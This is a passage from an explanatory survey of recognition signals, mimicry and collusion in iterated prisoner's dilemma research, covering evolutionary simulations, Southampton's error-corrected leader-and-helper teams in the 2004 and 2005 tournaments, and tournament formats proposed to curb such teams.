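The mutations in this sequence are also small. As finite automata, Handshake and the Collective Strategy each have four states: the opening C, the D that follows, steady cooperation and permanent defection. They differ only in the transition that follows a recognised opponent's defection, so one mutation turns the Collective Strategy into Handshake. If Handshake then plays D instead of C in its cooperating state, it becomes the mimic, and if the mimic opens with D instead of C, it becomes ALLD.

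### No strategy is safe from indirect invasion

Longer handshakes or closer monitoring of members would not solve the problem for good. García and van Veelen (2016) prove in *In and out of equilibrium I* that some neutral mutant can drift into a population at any equilibrium and create an advantage for a second mutant. The result applies to repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict and another round is likely enough. Players at an equilibrium follow a regular course, and a mutant can follow the same course while reacting differently to events that never occur there.

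These paths also lead from defection to cooperation. García and van Veelen's example starts with a population of ALLD and a neutral mutant called suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. Among defectors it always defects, so it scores the same as they do. A second mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. Over 200 rounds it gets 597 against suspicious tit-for-tat and 198 against ALLD, while the residents get 200 against each other. It can therefore invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 0.5 per cent of the population. Drift reaches that share far more easily than the 49.7 per cent that mimics need for cooperation to give way to defection.

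Such paths exist, but populations may rarely take them, a caveat included in an earlier working paper, *In and Out of Equilibrium*. García and van Veelen address this by simulating a population of finite automata with no limit on their number of states. The population starts as ALLD. In each generation, players meet in random pairs and play matches that continue after each round with probability 3/4. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that T is 4. Players reproduce in proportion to their scores, and each offspring has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating. A mutation adds or deletes a state, or changes a move or a transition.

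In populations of 512 and 1,024, the average payoff repeatedly rose to cooperative levels and fell back. García and van Veelen tested whether the common strategies were Nash equilibria by computing the best possible reply to each. Large populations spent almost all their time at such equilibria, so the cycles were more than noise around a single state. To see how a population left an equilibrium, they recorded which strategies made up at least 90 per cent of the population and checked whether a neutral mutant had come first. Such indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent at 1,000.

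The matches in these simulations last only four rounds on average, which makes it difficult to invade ALLD directly. With these payoffs, Handshake would need to make up 22 per cent of a population of ALLD to outscore the defectors, and TFT would need 17 per cent. Over 200 rounds, both need about a quarter of one per cent. Longer matches would therefore make defection much easier to invade directly, and indirect invasions might account for a smaller share of the moves towards cooperation. The route from cooperation to defection would not change in the same way, because punishment is more effective in longer matches.

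García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies cannot stop the cycles, and that the amount of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are. A handshake group lasts longer if mutations that remove punishment are rare. In García and van Veelen's automata, changing a single transition is enough to remove it.

*Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* (Pal, Lambert and Nowak, 2025) starts from a population that has lost its punishers, where everyone plays ALLC until a defector appears. When the number of defectors passes a threshold, some offspring of ALLC players switch to a rescue strategy that resists defectors, and ALLC may then recover. In the infinite-population version, ALLC reaches its highest share in a stable mixture with defectors and the rescue strategy at one particular mutation rate. The model contains no signal,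 but a similar mechanism might repair a population that has drifted to Handshake. The Collective Strategy could serve as the rescue strategy there, since it can recover from a small share even after mimics have become the majority.

### Recognition that helps members exploit outsiders

Handshake defects against outsiders, but a group could also use recognition to exploit them more subtly. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which cooperate with probabilities that depend on the previous round. With the right probabilities, a player can fix its opponent's long-run average score, whatever the opponent does. Extortionate versions instead fix the relation between the two players' scores in their own favour.

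*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) compares a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round with Pavlov, the usual name for the rule behind Fudenberg and Maskin's cooperative strategy. Pavlov cooperates only after rounds in which both players made the same move. The zero-determinant player wins every match between the two, averaging about 2.45 points to Pavlov's 2. But zero-determinant players also hold one another to 2, while Pavlov players get 3 from one another, so Pavlov takes over from any starting share. Extortionate players do even worse among themselves, averaging 1.

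Adami and Hintze remove this handicap by giving the strategy a tag, so that it cooperates with its own kind and uses the zero-determinant rule on everyone else. Members then get 3 from one another, and the strategy becomes evolutionarily stable against ALLD, which gets only 2 from it. But the tagged strategy must make up more than 20 per cent of a population of ALLD to outscore the defectors, compared with 0.25 per cent for Handshake over 200 rounds. This is because the tagged strategy averages only 0.75 against a defector, which gets 2, whereas Handshake soon defects and both players then get 1.

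A tagged strategy's stability also depends on no other group being able to recognise its own members. Adami and Hintze consider an opponent that also recognises its own kind, cooperating with them and defecting against the tagged players. The tagged strategy then needs more than 69 per cent of the population to drive this opponent out. Each group does well when it is common, so the group that starts with the larger share usually wins.

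Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can copy the tag or evolve longer memories. Members that recognise one another by their moves need to remember more than one round, and mutants can evolve that behave enough like members to escape exploitation while taking a little extra for themselves. Adami and Hintze argue for this arms race by comparison with hosts and parasites. The paper's simulations have no tags. They show that a population of zero-determinant players evolves into other strategies when the players' probabilities of cooperating can mutate.

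### How much it costs to deceive

Whether imitation is worthwhile also depends on how many points a player must give up to do it. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve together with players' preferences. Players meet at random for one round. Each player has preferences, which may differ from its actual payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication. Greater sophistication lowers a player's score. In some matches, the more sophisticated player sees its partner's preferences and deceives the partner, making it believe whatever the deceiver likes about the deceiver's intended move. In the remaining matches, both players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium based on them.

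Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. The proof applies Robson's argument to mutants that imitate the most sophisticated players in the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that only mutual cooperation can be stable.

Mutual cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, is no greater than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the smallest ratio, across all higher levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level. With the usual payoffs, the gain is 2. If deception costs 1 point and works 40 per cent of the time, its effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation is stable. If it works 60 per cent of the time, the effective cost is about 1.7 and cooperation is not stable. When cooperation is stable, nobody invests in deception.

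By this standard an opening sequence gives almost no protection, because a mimic can deceive members by playing C, D and give up no more payoff than a member does. In the repeated game, the Collective Strategy makes up for this by punishing the mimic in later rounds. Heller and Mohlin's players have no later rounds, so they can only detect a deceiver before they move.

When deception lowers the deceiver's payoff too little, the model has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between periods of naive cooperation and periods of inefficient play with many deceivers, and they point to Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycles as a related case. Their positive result also requires that undeceived players always see each other's preferences. If they fail to do so even rarely, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, even when deception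 greatly lowers the deceiver's payoff.

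## Controlled tournaments: how long the signal should be and how it survives noise

The Handshake scores so far assume that every move is played as intended. With noise, a player sometimes plays D when it meant C, or the reverse, and an error in the opening makes a member look like an outsider. Suppose each move has a one in ten chance of error. Two Handshake players then recognise each other only if all four of their opening moves are correct, which happens in 66 per cent of matches. In another 31 per cent, exactly one player gets its signal wrong. That player still recognises its partner and cooperates to the end, while the partner defects against it.

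Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, measured how much such slips matter and looked for ways to repair them. They ran round-robin tournaments with matches of 200 rounds, in which every program also played a copy of itself. The opponents were a fixed set of 18 strategies, including ALLC, ALLD, TFT, GRIM and Pavlov, several programs that repeat a pattern such as C, D, and one that moves at random. The strongest were two elaborate relatives of TFT. Gradual answers each new defection with a longer run of defections, and Adaptive keeps a running estimate of how cooperative its opponent is. Rogers and colleagues added a team of two to five players that used signals of 1 to 16 moves. In the noisy runs, each move had a 1 in 10 chance of being reversed.

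### The leader and its helpers

The team tries to get one member, the leader, to the top of the ranking. Every team player opens with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent does, and then acts on the sequence it has seen its opponent play.

| | Opponent gave the leader's signal | Opponent gave the helpers' signal | Opponent gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | always C | always D | C twice, then TFT |
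| Helper | always C | always C | always D |

After the signal, a leader gets 5 points a round from a helper, while the helper gets nothing. Helpers also defect against every outsider, which lowers the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader cooperates with its own signal only because it has to play a copy of itself. Rogers and colleagues chose TFT as the leader's default because researchers understand it well, although it came only fourth among the 18 strategies without noise and sixth with noise.

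The leader and the helpers need different signals to limit what an impostor can gain. If they shared one, helpers would have to accept defection from anybody who gave it, and an outsider could learn the signal by playing any helper. With two signals, an outsider that plays a helper sees only the helpers' signal, and copying it brings mutual cooperation at best.

Rogers and colleagues describe an older design by Delahaye and Mathieu in which the helpers recognised nobody. The helpers defected for fifty rounds and then cooperated unconditionally. In that version of the game, a player could leave a match and collect 2 points for each remaining round, so most opponents left before the cooperation began, but the leader was programmed to wait for it.

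### Too short or too long

A team with signals of L moves uses two of the 2^L possible sequences. If it picks them at random, an outsider's opening matches one of them with probability 2/2^L, so the probability of correctly identifying an outsider, which Rogers and colleagues call discrimination, is 1 − 2/2^L. With one-move signals it is zero, because the two signals must be C and D, and every opponent plays one of them.

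A false match can do a lot of damage. If ALLD happens to give the leader's signal, it exploits a helper for the rest of the match. If the leader mistakes TFT for a helper, it defects for nearly 200 rounds and gets about 1 point a round instead of the 3 it could have had.

Longer signals make false matches rarer but take up rounds when the leader could be exploiting its helpers. The leader earns about 2.25 points a round during a randomly chosen signal, instead of 5 from exploiting a helper, so each extra move loses it about 2.75 points per helper. Without noise, the best length was about 7 moves, where discrimination is already 0.984. The leader's advantage over TFT shrank gradually with longer signals and collapsed with shorter ones. The best length stayed the same whether the team had two members or five, and whether a team of five faced 6 opponents or 30.

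Noise adds a reason to keep the signal short. Two team members recognise each other only if both play their whole sequence correctly, which takes 2L correct moves. If each move goes wrong with probability g, the probability of recognition is (1 − g)^(2L). For g = 0.1, the table gives this probability and the probability of correctly identifying an outsider. The last column gives their product, which is the chance that a player identifies one outsider and that the player and one fellow member recognise each other.

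| Length of signal | Discrimination | Recognition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.349 | 0.327 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.229 | 0.225 |

The product is only a rough guide, because the two kinds of mistake lose different numbers of points. It still peaks at three moves, which is also the best length Rogers and colleagues found in their noisy tournaments. The probabilities they measured in simulations closely matched both formulas.

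Even at the best length, a signal fails in nearly half of the matches between team members. If the leader's signal fails, the helper defects against it, the leader also defects, and each gets about 1 point a round. If the helper's signal fails, the helper still recognises the leader and cooperates, but the leader falls back on TFT. The two end up cooperating with each other, and the leader gets about 3 points a round instead of 5.

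### Signals that can be repaired

Engineers had already solved this problem for telephone lines and computers, where noise flips 0s and 1s. They send more symbols than the message needs, so that the receiver can work out what the sender meant. In the simplest scheme (MacKay, 2003), the sender sends each symbol three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. This cuts a 10 per cent error rate to about 3 per cent. If a team sent each move of a three-move signal three times, its members would recognise each other 84 per cent of the time instead of 53, but the signal would take nine rounds.

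A better method uses each extra symbol to check several others at once. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, built a code of seven positions on this principle. Written in C and D, it works as follows. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message. Positions 1, 2 and 4 are checks, and the sender chooses each of them so that the number of Cs in a certain group of positions is even:

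- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The message C, C, D, D fills positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the checks in positions 1, 2 and 4 come out as D, C and C, so the player should open with D C C C C D D. If noise turns the fifth move into D, the opponent sees D C C C D D D and counts the Cs in each check's group. Check 1 has one C and fails, check 2 has two and passes, and check 4 has one and fails. The numbers of the failed checks, 1 and 4, add up to 5, which is the position of the mistake. The opponent changes that move back to C and has the original signal.

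The sum always gives the position of a single wrong move, because each position belongs to exactly the checks whose numbers add up to it. Any two of the 16 possible signals also differ in at least three places, so one wrong move leaves a sequence closer to the correct signal than to any other. If two moves are wrong, the receiver changes a third, correct move and ends up with a different signal.

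The code corrects one mistake, so a player's seven-move signal is read correctly if it contains at most one, which happens with probability 0.9^7 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6, or 0.850. Recognition requires both players' signals to be read correctly, so its probability is 0.850 squared, or 0.723. With a plain seven-move signal, the probability is 0.229. However, the code makes outsiders harder to identify, because it reduces the 128 possible sequences to 16 distinct signals. The team uses two of them, so an outsider is correctly identified with probability 1 − 2/16, or 0.875.

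Rogers and colleagues tried two longer codes. The first joins two Hamming blocks into a signal of 14 moves. This raises discrimination to 0.992, but recognition drops to 0.523 (their table prints 0.527) because all four blocks, two from each player, must be decoded correctly. The second, a Bose–Ray-Chaudhuri–Hocquenghem (BCH) code, has 32 signals of 15 moves. Any two signals differ in at least seven places, so a receiver can correct up to three mistakes. A player makes three or fewer mistakes in 15 moves with probability 0.944, which gives a recognition probability of 0.892. Repeating each move of a five-move signal three times also takes 15 rounds and provides 32 signals, but its recognition probability would be only 0.753.

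Error correction makes the receiver accept more sequences, so it is also more likely to mistake an outsider for a group member. Under the BCH code, the receiver treats 576 different openings as the leader's signal, because each differs from it in at most three places. The paper's discrimination figure of 0.937 is for a receiver that assigns every opening to one of the 32 signals. A stricter receiver that rejected openings with more than three apparent mistakes would correctly identify about 96.5 per cent of random openings as coming from outsiders.

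### What the team gained

Rogers and colleagues ran each code in 1,000 noisy tournaments against all 18 opponents, drawing new signals at random each time. The last two columns of the table give the leader's score divided by the score of the ordinary TFT player in the same tournament.

| Signal | Moves | Discrimination | Recognition | Product | Leader ÷ TFT, one helper | Leader ÷ TFT, four helpers |
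|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 0.399 | 1.043 | 1.141 |
| Two Hamming blocks | 14 | 0.992 | 0.523 | 0.519 | 1.044 | 1.159 |
| One Hamming block | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 | 0.633 | 1.055 | 1.184 |
| BCH | 15 | 0.938 | 0.892 | 0.836 | 1.062 | 1.221 |

The product ranks the four signals in the same order as the tournaments did. It also shows that two Hamming blocks beat the plain signal because they make far fewer mistakes about outsiders, even though they take eleven more rounds and fail slightly more often between members. With four helpers, the BCH code brought the leader close to the best result that any signal achieved without noise.

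The leader plays TFT against outsiders, so its lead over the ordinary TFT player comes from the team. In a noisy field without a team, TFT averages 2.245 points a round. With four helpers present, the leader averages 2.568, about 14 per cent above that baseline, and the ordinary TFT player averages 2.103. The leader therefore scores 22 per cent more than the ordinary player. The part of this gap not explained by the leader's own gain comes from the helpers defecting against the ordinary player.

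A high average doesn't guarantee first place, so Rogers and colleagues also counted how often a member of the team won the tournament. Each figure below is a percentage of 500 tournaments with the BCH code.

| Noise level | Team of 2 | Team of 3 | Team of 4 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 | 83 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 43 | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| 0.10 | 48 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| 0.15 | 44 | 79 | 91 | 93 |
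| 0.20 | 36 | 69 | 87 | 93 |

A team of three, a seventh of the field, won 86 per cent of the tournaments at a noise level of 1 in 10. Teams of every size won more often with a little noise than with none. Noise makes the signal less reliable, but it lowers the opponents' scores more than the team's.

For the team of two, the paper's text gives 3.4 per cent without noise and 70.2 per cent at a noise level of 0.20, but its table gives 0 and 36. The discrepancy appears to come from an earlier version published as a book chapter, *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, by Rogers, Dash and colleagues. The chapter's table lists 3.4 and 70.2 for a team of three, but the accompanying sentence already assigns them to a team of two. The later paper kept the sentence but has a new table.

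The two tables also disagree by much more than their stated margins of error. At a noise level of 0.10, a team of two wins 22.4 per cent of tournaments in the chapter and 48 per cent in the paper. A team of three without noise wins 3.4 per cent in one and 36 per cent in the other. In both tables, teams of four and five win more than 80 per cent of tournaments at every noise level, so the results for these larger teams are more reliable than those for teams of two or three.

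### Why helpers do well under noise

In the noisy tournaments with the BCH code, the helpers did not finish near the bottom, even though they give away points to the leader. When the team had four or five members, the helpers took all the places directly behind the leader. With four helpers, each averaged about 2.29 points a round, while the best outsider, Gradual, averaged 2.218.

Noise hurts players that cooperate through reciprocity. When one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and further accidents push them into alternating or mutual defection. Over a long match, each gets about 2.25 points a round, the same as two players moving at random. Two helpers that have recognised each other ignore accidents and keep cooperating, which earns each of them 2.89 points a round at a noise level of 1 in 10. Without noise, recognition gives them no advantage over two TFT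 players, who also get 3 points a round.

With noise, the helpers' matches within the team more than make up for their sacrifice. In a team with four helpers, each helper scores about 2.89 points a round against the other three and its own copy, and about 0.41 against the leader, for an average of 2.39 before any losses from signalling. The average is almost the same without noise, 2.4, but the leading outsiders then score much more. In the field without a team, Adaptive averages 2.888 without noise and 2.329 with it.

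After its signal, a helper plays ALLD against outsiders, and this policy works better with noise. ALLD ranks 15th of the 18 strategies without noise and fifth with it, and its average score rises from 2.175 to 2.278.

The earlier point that helpers die out in a reproducing population holds only for helpers that score badly, as they usually do without noise. Under noise, a helper that also cooperates with other helpers can outscore the outsiders, so a contest that removes the weakest players won't necessarily remove the helpers.

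### Opponents that never learn the signal

The 18 opponents were fixed programs, and none was designed to detect the team's signals, so the discrimination formula covers only accidental matches. A mimic programmed with the sequence can play 15 moves as easily as three, so the best lengths found in these experiments don't show how to keep mimics out.

The accidents depend on the opponents. In the book chapter, Rogers and colleagues point out that noise can easily turn an opponent's usual opening into a signal that resembles it, so a team should choose signals unlike the openings it expects to meet. For the competitions they entered in 2004 and 2005, they tested every possible pair of signals against the same 18 strategies and kept the pair that caused the fewest errors. That pair might do worse against opponents with different habits.

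Their competition players also had a safeguard that the experiments did not test. After a helper accepts another player as a fellow helper, it keeps tracking that player's moves and starts defecting if the player defects more often than a few accidents would explain. This is the Collective Strategy's check, adapted to noise. It cannot expose a false leader, because a real leader is supposed to defect. At a noise level of 1 in 10, a mimic that gave the leader's signal would get about 4.41 points a round from each helper, the same as the leader.

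Rogers and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a tournament, since each opponent meets the leader only once and has little chance to learn its signal. That is reasonable if programmers keep their signals secret until the contest, but it does not hold over generations, for the reason given earlier. The book chapter leaves evolving opponents to future work.

In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich, rival entrants in the same competitions, guard against false leaders by making the leader prove its identity repeatedly. A match opens with C from the leader and D from the helper. The leader's next two moves signal when the next check is due. DD means a cycle of 26 rounds, CD 19, DC 15 and CC 8. The leader must defect on every move between checks and play C at each check. If it deviates, the helper defects for the rest of the match, so a mimic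 that knows only the opening is soon exposed. Each cycle lowers the leader's score by 5 to 9 points compared with uninterrupted exploitation.

This defence works badly under noise, because one accidental move looks like a breach of the rules. At a noise level of 1 in 10, two players have about a 0.4 per cent chance of completing a 26-round cycle without a wrong move. Slany and Kienreich did not design the scheme for noise and suggest letting the partner make a certain number of mistakes. An impostor could use the same allowance, so tolerating more mistakes makes a team easier to deceive.

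## The 2004 and 2005 competitions, and attempts to stop teams

Rogers and colleagues took the 18 opponents in those experiments from earlier studies. Their teams faced other researchers' programs in two public competitions, which Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao ran in 2004 and 2005 to mark twenty years since Axelrod published his results. The organisers changed Axelrod's rules by adding leagues with noise and inviting researchers to enter more than one program.

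Wolfgang Slany had already entered a leader with helpers in 1988, in a competition that Thomas Grechenig organised, and Slany and Kienreich know of no earlier case. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu, whom Rogers and colleagues credit with first defining the two roles, published their version in 1993 in *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*. They called the roles *maître* and *esclaves*, the source of the "master and slaves" of older papers. In their experiments the helpers scored badly, but the leader won consistently.

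### Southampton's win in 2004

The 2004 competition had 223 entries. Slany and Kienreich, who entered both a single program and a team, reproduce the top of the noise-free results table.

| Rank | Program | What it was | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | standard program | 100,611 |
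| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich's single program | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT | leader of Slany and Kienreich's team | 96,291 |

The winner, a Southampton program, scored 16 per cent more than GRIM, the best program outside the team. GRIM probably owed its place to an error in running the contest, which let it play 0.92 per cent more than OmegaTitForTat. With its score scaled up to match, OmegaTitForTat would have had about 101,530 points and finished fourth. A Southampton leader also won the noisy league. Rogers and colleagues put their winning margin in 2004 at 13 per cent, which does not match the noise-free table and probably refers to the noisy league.

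Accounts differ on how many programs Southampton entered. Press reports gave the number as 60, which Glynatsi and Knight (2020) repeat in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*. Slany and Kienreich put it at 112, though they were not sure that all of them belonged to one group. Rogers and colleagues, who wrote the programs, report four teams of 28, which combined two kinds of leader with two kinds of helper. That also makes 112, just over half of the field, and their account is the best evidence of what they entered.

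GRIM's score leaves some doubt about how many of the 112 acted as helpers. If 108 did and matches lasted 200 rounds, the average Slany and Kienreich use, GRIM would get about 200 points from each helper and rarely more than 600 from anyone else, for a total of about 90,600. It scored 10,000 more than that, so either the matches were longer on average or many of the programs did not defect against GRIM throughout. With 60 helpers the limit would be about 109,800, which is above its actual score.

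Slany and Kienreich had also tried to win by entering many strategies. One of their entries was an "emperor" with 11,110 separately named clones, of which the organisers admitted one. Slany and Kienreich calculate that 100 more helpers would have put ADEPT 43 per cent ahead of Southampton's winner, but far fewer would have been enough to win. Each extra helper gives its leader about 1,000 points and everyone else about 200, so ADEPT needed 26 more to make up its deficit of 20,766 points, or a few more after allowing for the points it loses while signalling.

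They also tested whether the organisers would notice a disguised team. They submitted a leader and a helper under the name Constantin Ionescu, supposedly a student in Timișoara, using a free Romanian email account and putting deliberate typing errors in the message. The organisers did not notice, although they declined to copy the helper as often as "Constantin" asked. Only one of the two programs needed to look like an ordinary entry for the trick to work.

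### The 2005 contest, with a limit of 20 entries

For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 players. By then many more researchers were entering teams. The noise-free league had 192 entries, and leaders of different teams took three of the top four places. Slany and Kienreich's CosaNostra team won the league, and their disguised leader came fifth.

CosaNostra uses the repeated checks described in the previous section, in which the leader must play C at intervals it has announced in advance. In the published code, when a check fails, the leader falls back on OmegaTitForTat, a version of TFT that plays an extra C to break up a run of alternating retaliation and defects permanently against opponents whose moves look random. The leader opens with C because GRIM would never cooperate again after an opening D.

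In this code the helpers recognise only the leader. Each helper opens with D and expects a C in return, so when two of them meet, both conclude that they face an outsider and defect for the rest of the game. Southampton's helpers, by contrast, cooperate with one another.

Southampton won the noisy league in 2005 with a single team, which had a TFT-playing leader and used the 15-move BCH code. The leader averaged 5 per cent more than the runner-up over five runs. The other teams did much worse there than in the noise-free league, and Rogers and colleagues attribute the difference to Southampton's error-correcting code. The result supports their experiments, since this time the opponents were programs that other researchers had entered to win, including rival teams.

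### Why a large enough group beats any single program

Slany and Kienreich also work out when a group must win. They consider n programs that play one another in matches so long that signalling barely affects the scores, with m of the programs helping one leader. The best program without helpers gets 3 points a round from each opponent except the helpers, which give it 1 each, for a total of 3n − 2m. A leader that does equally well against outsiders but gets 5 from each helper totals 3n + 2m. This puts it 4m points a round ahead, so even one helper is enough for it to win.

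The leader can also win with a lower score against outsiders than the best single program gets. If it averages 2.5 points against them and that program averages 3, its helpers need to make up more than a ninth of the field. Part of this advantage comes from the helpers defecting against outsiders. If they cooperated instead, they would need to make up more than a fifth.

A group without a leader, whose members cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, must make up more than half of the field to outscore the rest. This is nearly the same threshold as for Handshake among TFT players. A leader allows a small team to win because the team no longer needs good scores from most of its members.

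The argument is correct under its assumptions, which include that outsiders do not collude and that nobody imitates the leader's signal. Slany and Kienreich go further and predict that groups will dominate all future competitions. That prediction depends on organisers allowing several entries from one source, or failing to notice them.

### Helpers by accident

The 2005 competition also had a league of 50 entries, with only one program allowed per team. Jiawei Li's APavlov, which plays TFT for six rounds before classifying its opponent, beat OmegaTitForTat by 1.2 per cent to win the league. The narrow margin made Slany and Kienreich suspicious, so they examined the programs at the bottom of the table. The last three had scored less than a program that moves at random.

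Two of these programs, TCO3 and ALT, behaved like helpers. After eight or nine rounds against APavlov, they always cooperated while it always defected. They did the same for OmegaTitForTat a few rounds later, but not for TFT. Slany and Kienreich knew they had not arranged this for OmegaTitForTat. They conclude that both winners had accidentally set off some trigger in the losing programs, "taking over someone else's hitman", and that APavlov had most likely not colluded either.

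The printed moves fit a simpler explanation, in which there is no trigger. In every round shown, TCO3 and ALT play the opposite of their opponent's previous move, after opening with C. Against a program of this type, TFT falls into a four-round cycle that gives it 2.25 points a round. OmegaTitForTat and APavlov instead defect permanently once an opponent seems erratic, and a program that always does the opposite then cooperates permanently. This rule is an extremely bad way to play, and in the match records alone it looks the same as a program built to serve a leader.

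### Can anyone prove collusion?

Slany and Kienreich prove that no general method can detect collusion, narrowly defined. Such a method would have to decide, for any two programs and any numbers i and j, whether both programs produce at least i + j moves and, after the first i moves, one plays only D and the other only C for the next j moves.

No method can always determine whether two players collude, as defined. For any computer program M, we can build one player that runs M and, if M stops, produces i Cs followed by j Ds, and a second that simply produces i + j Cs. The two collude exactly when M stops, so a method that always detected collusion could also determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs.

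This has little bearing on a contest of fixed length. The proof needs a player that may compute forever without making a move, but organisers can disqualify a program that fails to move in time, then play every pair for 200 rounds and see the result. The two players in the proof also ignore each other's moves, so the difficulty does not come from recognition. The difficulty would return in matches of unlimited length, because a programmer could write a helper that starts to serve its leader only when some long calculation finishes, and no method could always predict whether it will finish.

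It is harder for a judge to tell why a program cooperated. ALLD and ALLC collude under this definition whenever they meet, although neither recognises its opponent, and Slany and Kienreich accept that formal methods alone cannot decide what counts as real collusion. A judge can see from the match records which programs gave one entrant thousands of points, and so does not have to discover the secret signal. Finding a 30-move signal by trial and error would be hopeless, since there are more than a billion possible sequences. But the judge needs other evidence, such as the source code or the identity of the entrants, to tell a helper from a bad program. Slany and Kienreich note that a team could also hide its pattern by inserting random moves, though this would lower its leader's score.

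### Formats meant to weaken teams

Organisers can also change the scoring so that sacrifice stops paying. The project group that wrote *Endbericht der PG 474* (Baranski, Ehlers and colleagues, 2006), a final report in German on new approaches to the prisoner's dilemma, proposed three formats, which Rogers and colleagues describe and test. All three repeat the round robin:

- In the ecological format, high scorers get more copies in the next round robin, until copies of one player fill the field.
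- In "remove worst overall", the player with the lowest total over all round robins so far drops out, until one player is left.
- In "remove worst", the player with the lowest score in the latest round robin drops out.

All of these formats are meant to eliminate the low-scoring helpers early, so that the leader has to play on without them. The Dortmund group found each format moderately effective without noise. Rogers and colleagues then ran 500 contests of each type with their 18 opponents, the BCH code and a noise level of 1 in 10. The table gives the percentage of contests that a member of the team won.

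| Format | Team of 2 | Team of 3 | Team of 4 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round robin | 48 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| Ecological | 61 | 77 | 88 | 94 |
| Remove worst overall | 77 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Remove worst | 46 | 49 | 51 | 55 |

The "remove worst overall" rule helps the team. Helpers score well under noise, so the outsiders drop out first and the team makes up a growing share of the remaining players. A team of three or more won every time.

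"Remove worst" cut the win rate of a team of five from 96 to 55 per cent, still far ahead of the next most successful player, a generous version of TFT, which won 20 per cent. Rogers and colleagues attribute the drop to luck, because a single noisy round robin decides each elimination and the field gets smaller each time. When they averaged several round robins before each elimination, the team did better in all three formats than in an ordinary tournament.

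The formats still work to some extent without noise, where helpers do badly. The noisy field also did not contain a second team or a mimic. A mimic that gave the leader's signal would gain more in these formats than in a single round robin, because its high score would carry it through to later round robins.

Organisers can also correct the results afterwards. Each match in a round robin is separate, so leaving out one program does not alter how the others played. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated average scores from the 2005 competition as if the excluded participants had never entered. Au was studying DBS, a program that tries to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. It had finished third in the noisy league, behind the leaders of two teams. This method lets everyone see what difference the helpers made, but someone still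 has to decide which programs were helpers.

### What a team's win says about cooperation

The case that Southampton cheated is weak. The call for entries allowed cooperating strategies, the programs made only legal moves, and the University of Southampton itself announced the win as a victory for agents that collude. Many people still thought the team had just found a loophole, and Glynatsi and Knight quote a complaint that the strategy "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma" because the prisoners are not supposed to communicate.

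A better objection, made in the blog post *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004), is that a helper has no reason to take part. A mutant that recognised leaders and always defected against them, while playing tit for tat with everyone else, would outscore the helper. Once such mutants replaced the helpers, the leaders would have no one to exploit. Helpers related to the leader, as in an ant colony, would gain from its success, but then the true payoffs would no longer be those of a prisoner's dilemma.

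This objection still holds even though noise lets helpers outscore outsiders. At a noise level of 1 in 10, a helper gets about 0.41 points a round from the leader but would get 1.29 by defecting. A mutant that defected against leaders but still cooperated with other helpers would spread among the helpers.

In the comments under Bertram's post *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin pointed out that the team won only because the contest ranked individual programs, since its average score was apparently low. When a reader asked what the helpers gained, another commenter replied that life has many such prizes, and gave the example of soldiers who die for an empire. Patri Friedman disputed the comparison because soldiers use up resources before they die, whereas the extra entries were free. Li and colleagues think the arrangement makes economic sense only if the leader's victory is worth more than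 the helpers lose, as it can be when the winner takes everything.

TFT's reputation also rests on contests and is open to a similar criticism. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and more recent data, and found that TFT's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the measure of success. But TFT earned its points by getting cooperation from programs written to win, whereas Southampton's leader got many of its points from programs written to lose to it.

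The competitions are good evidence that a team's programs can recognise one another among a hundred or more programs from other entrants, even under noise. But they are poor evidence on whether recognition can sustain cooperation, because the entrants fixed the helpers' behaviour in advance and no program could leave the team or copy its signal.

### Handshakes without a team

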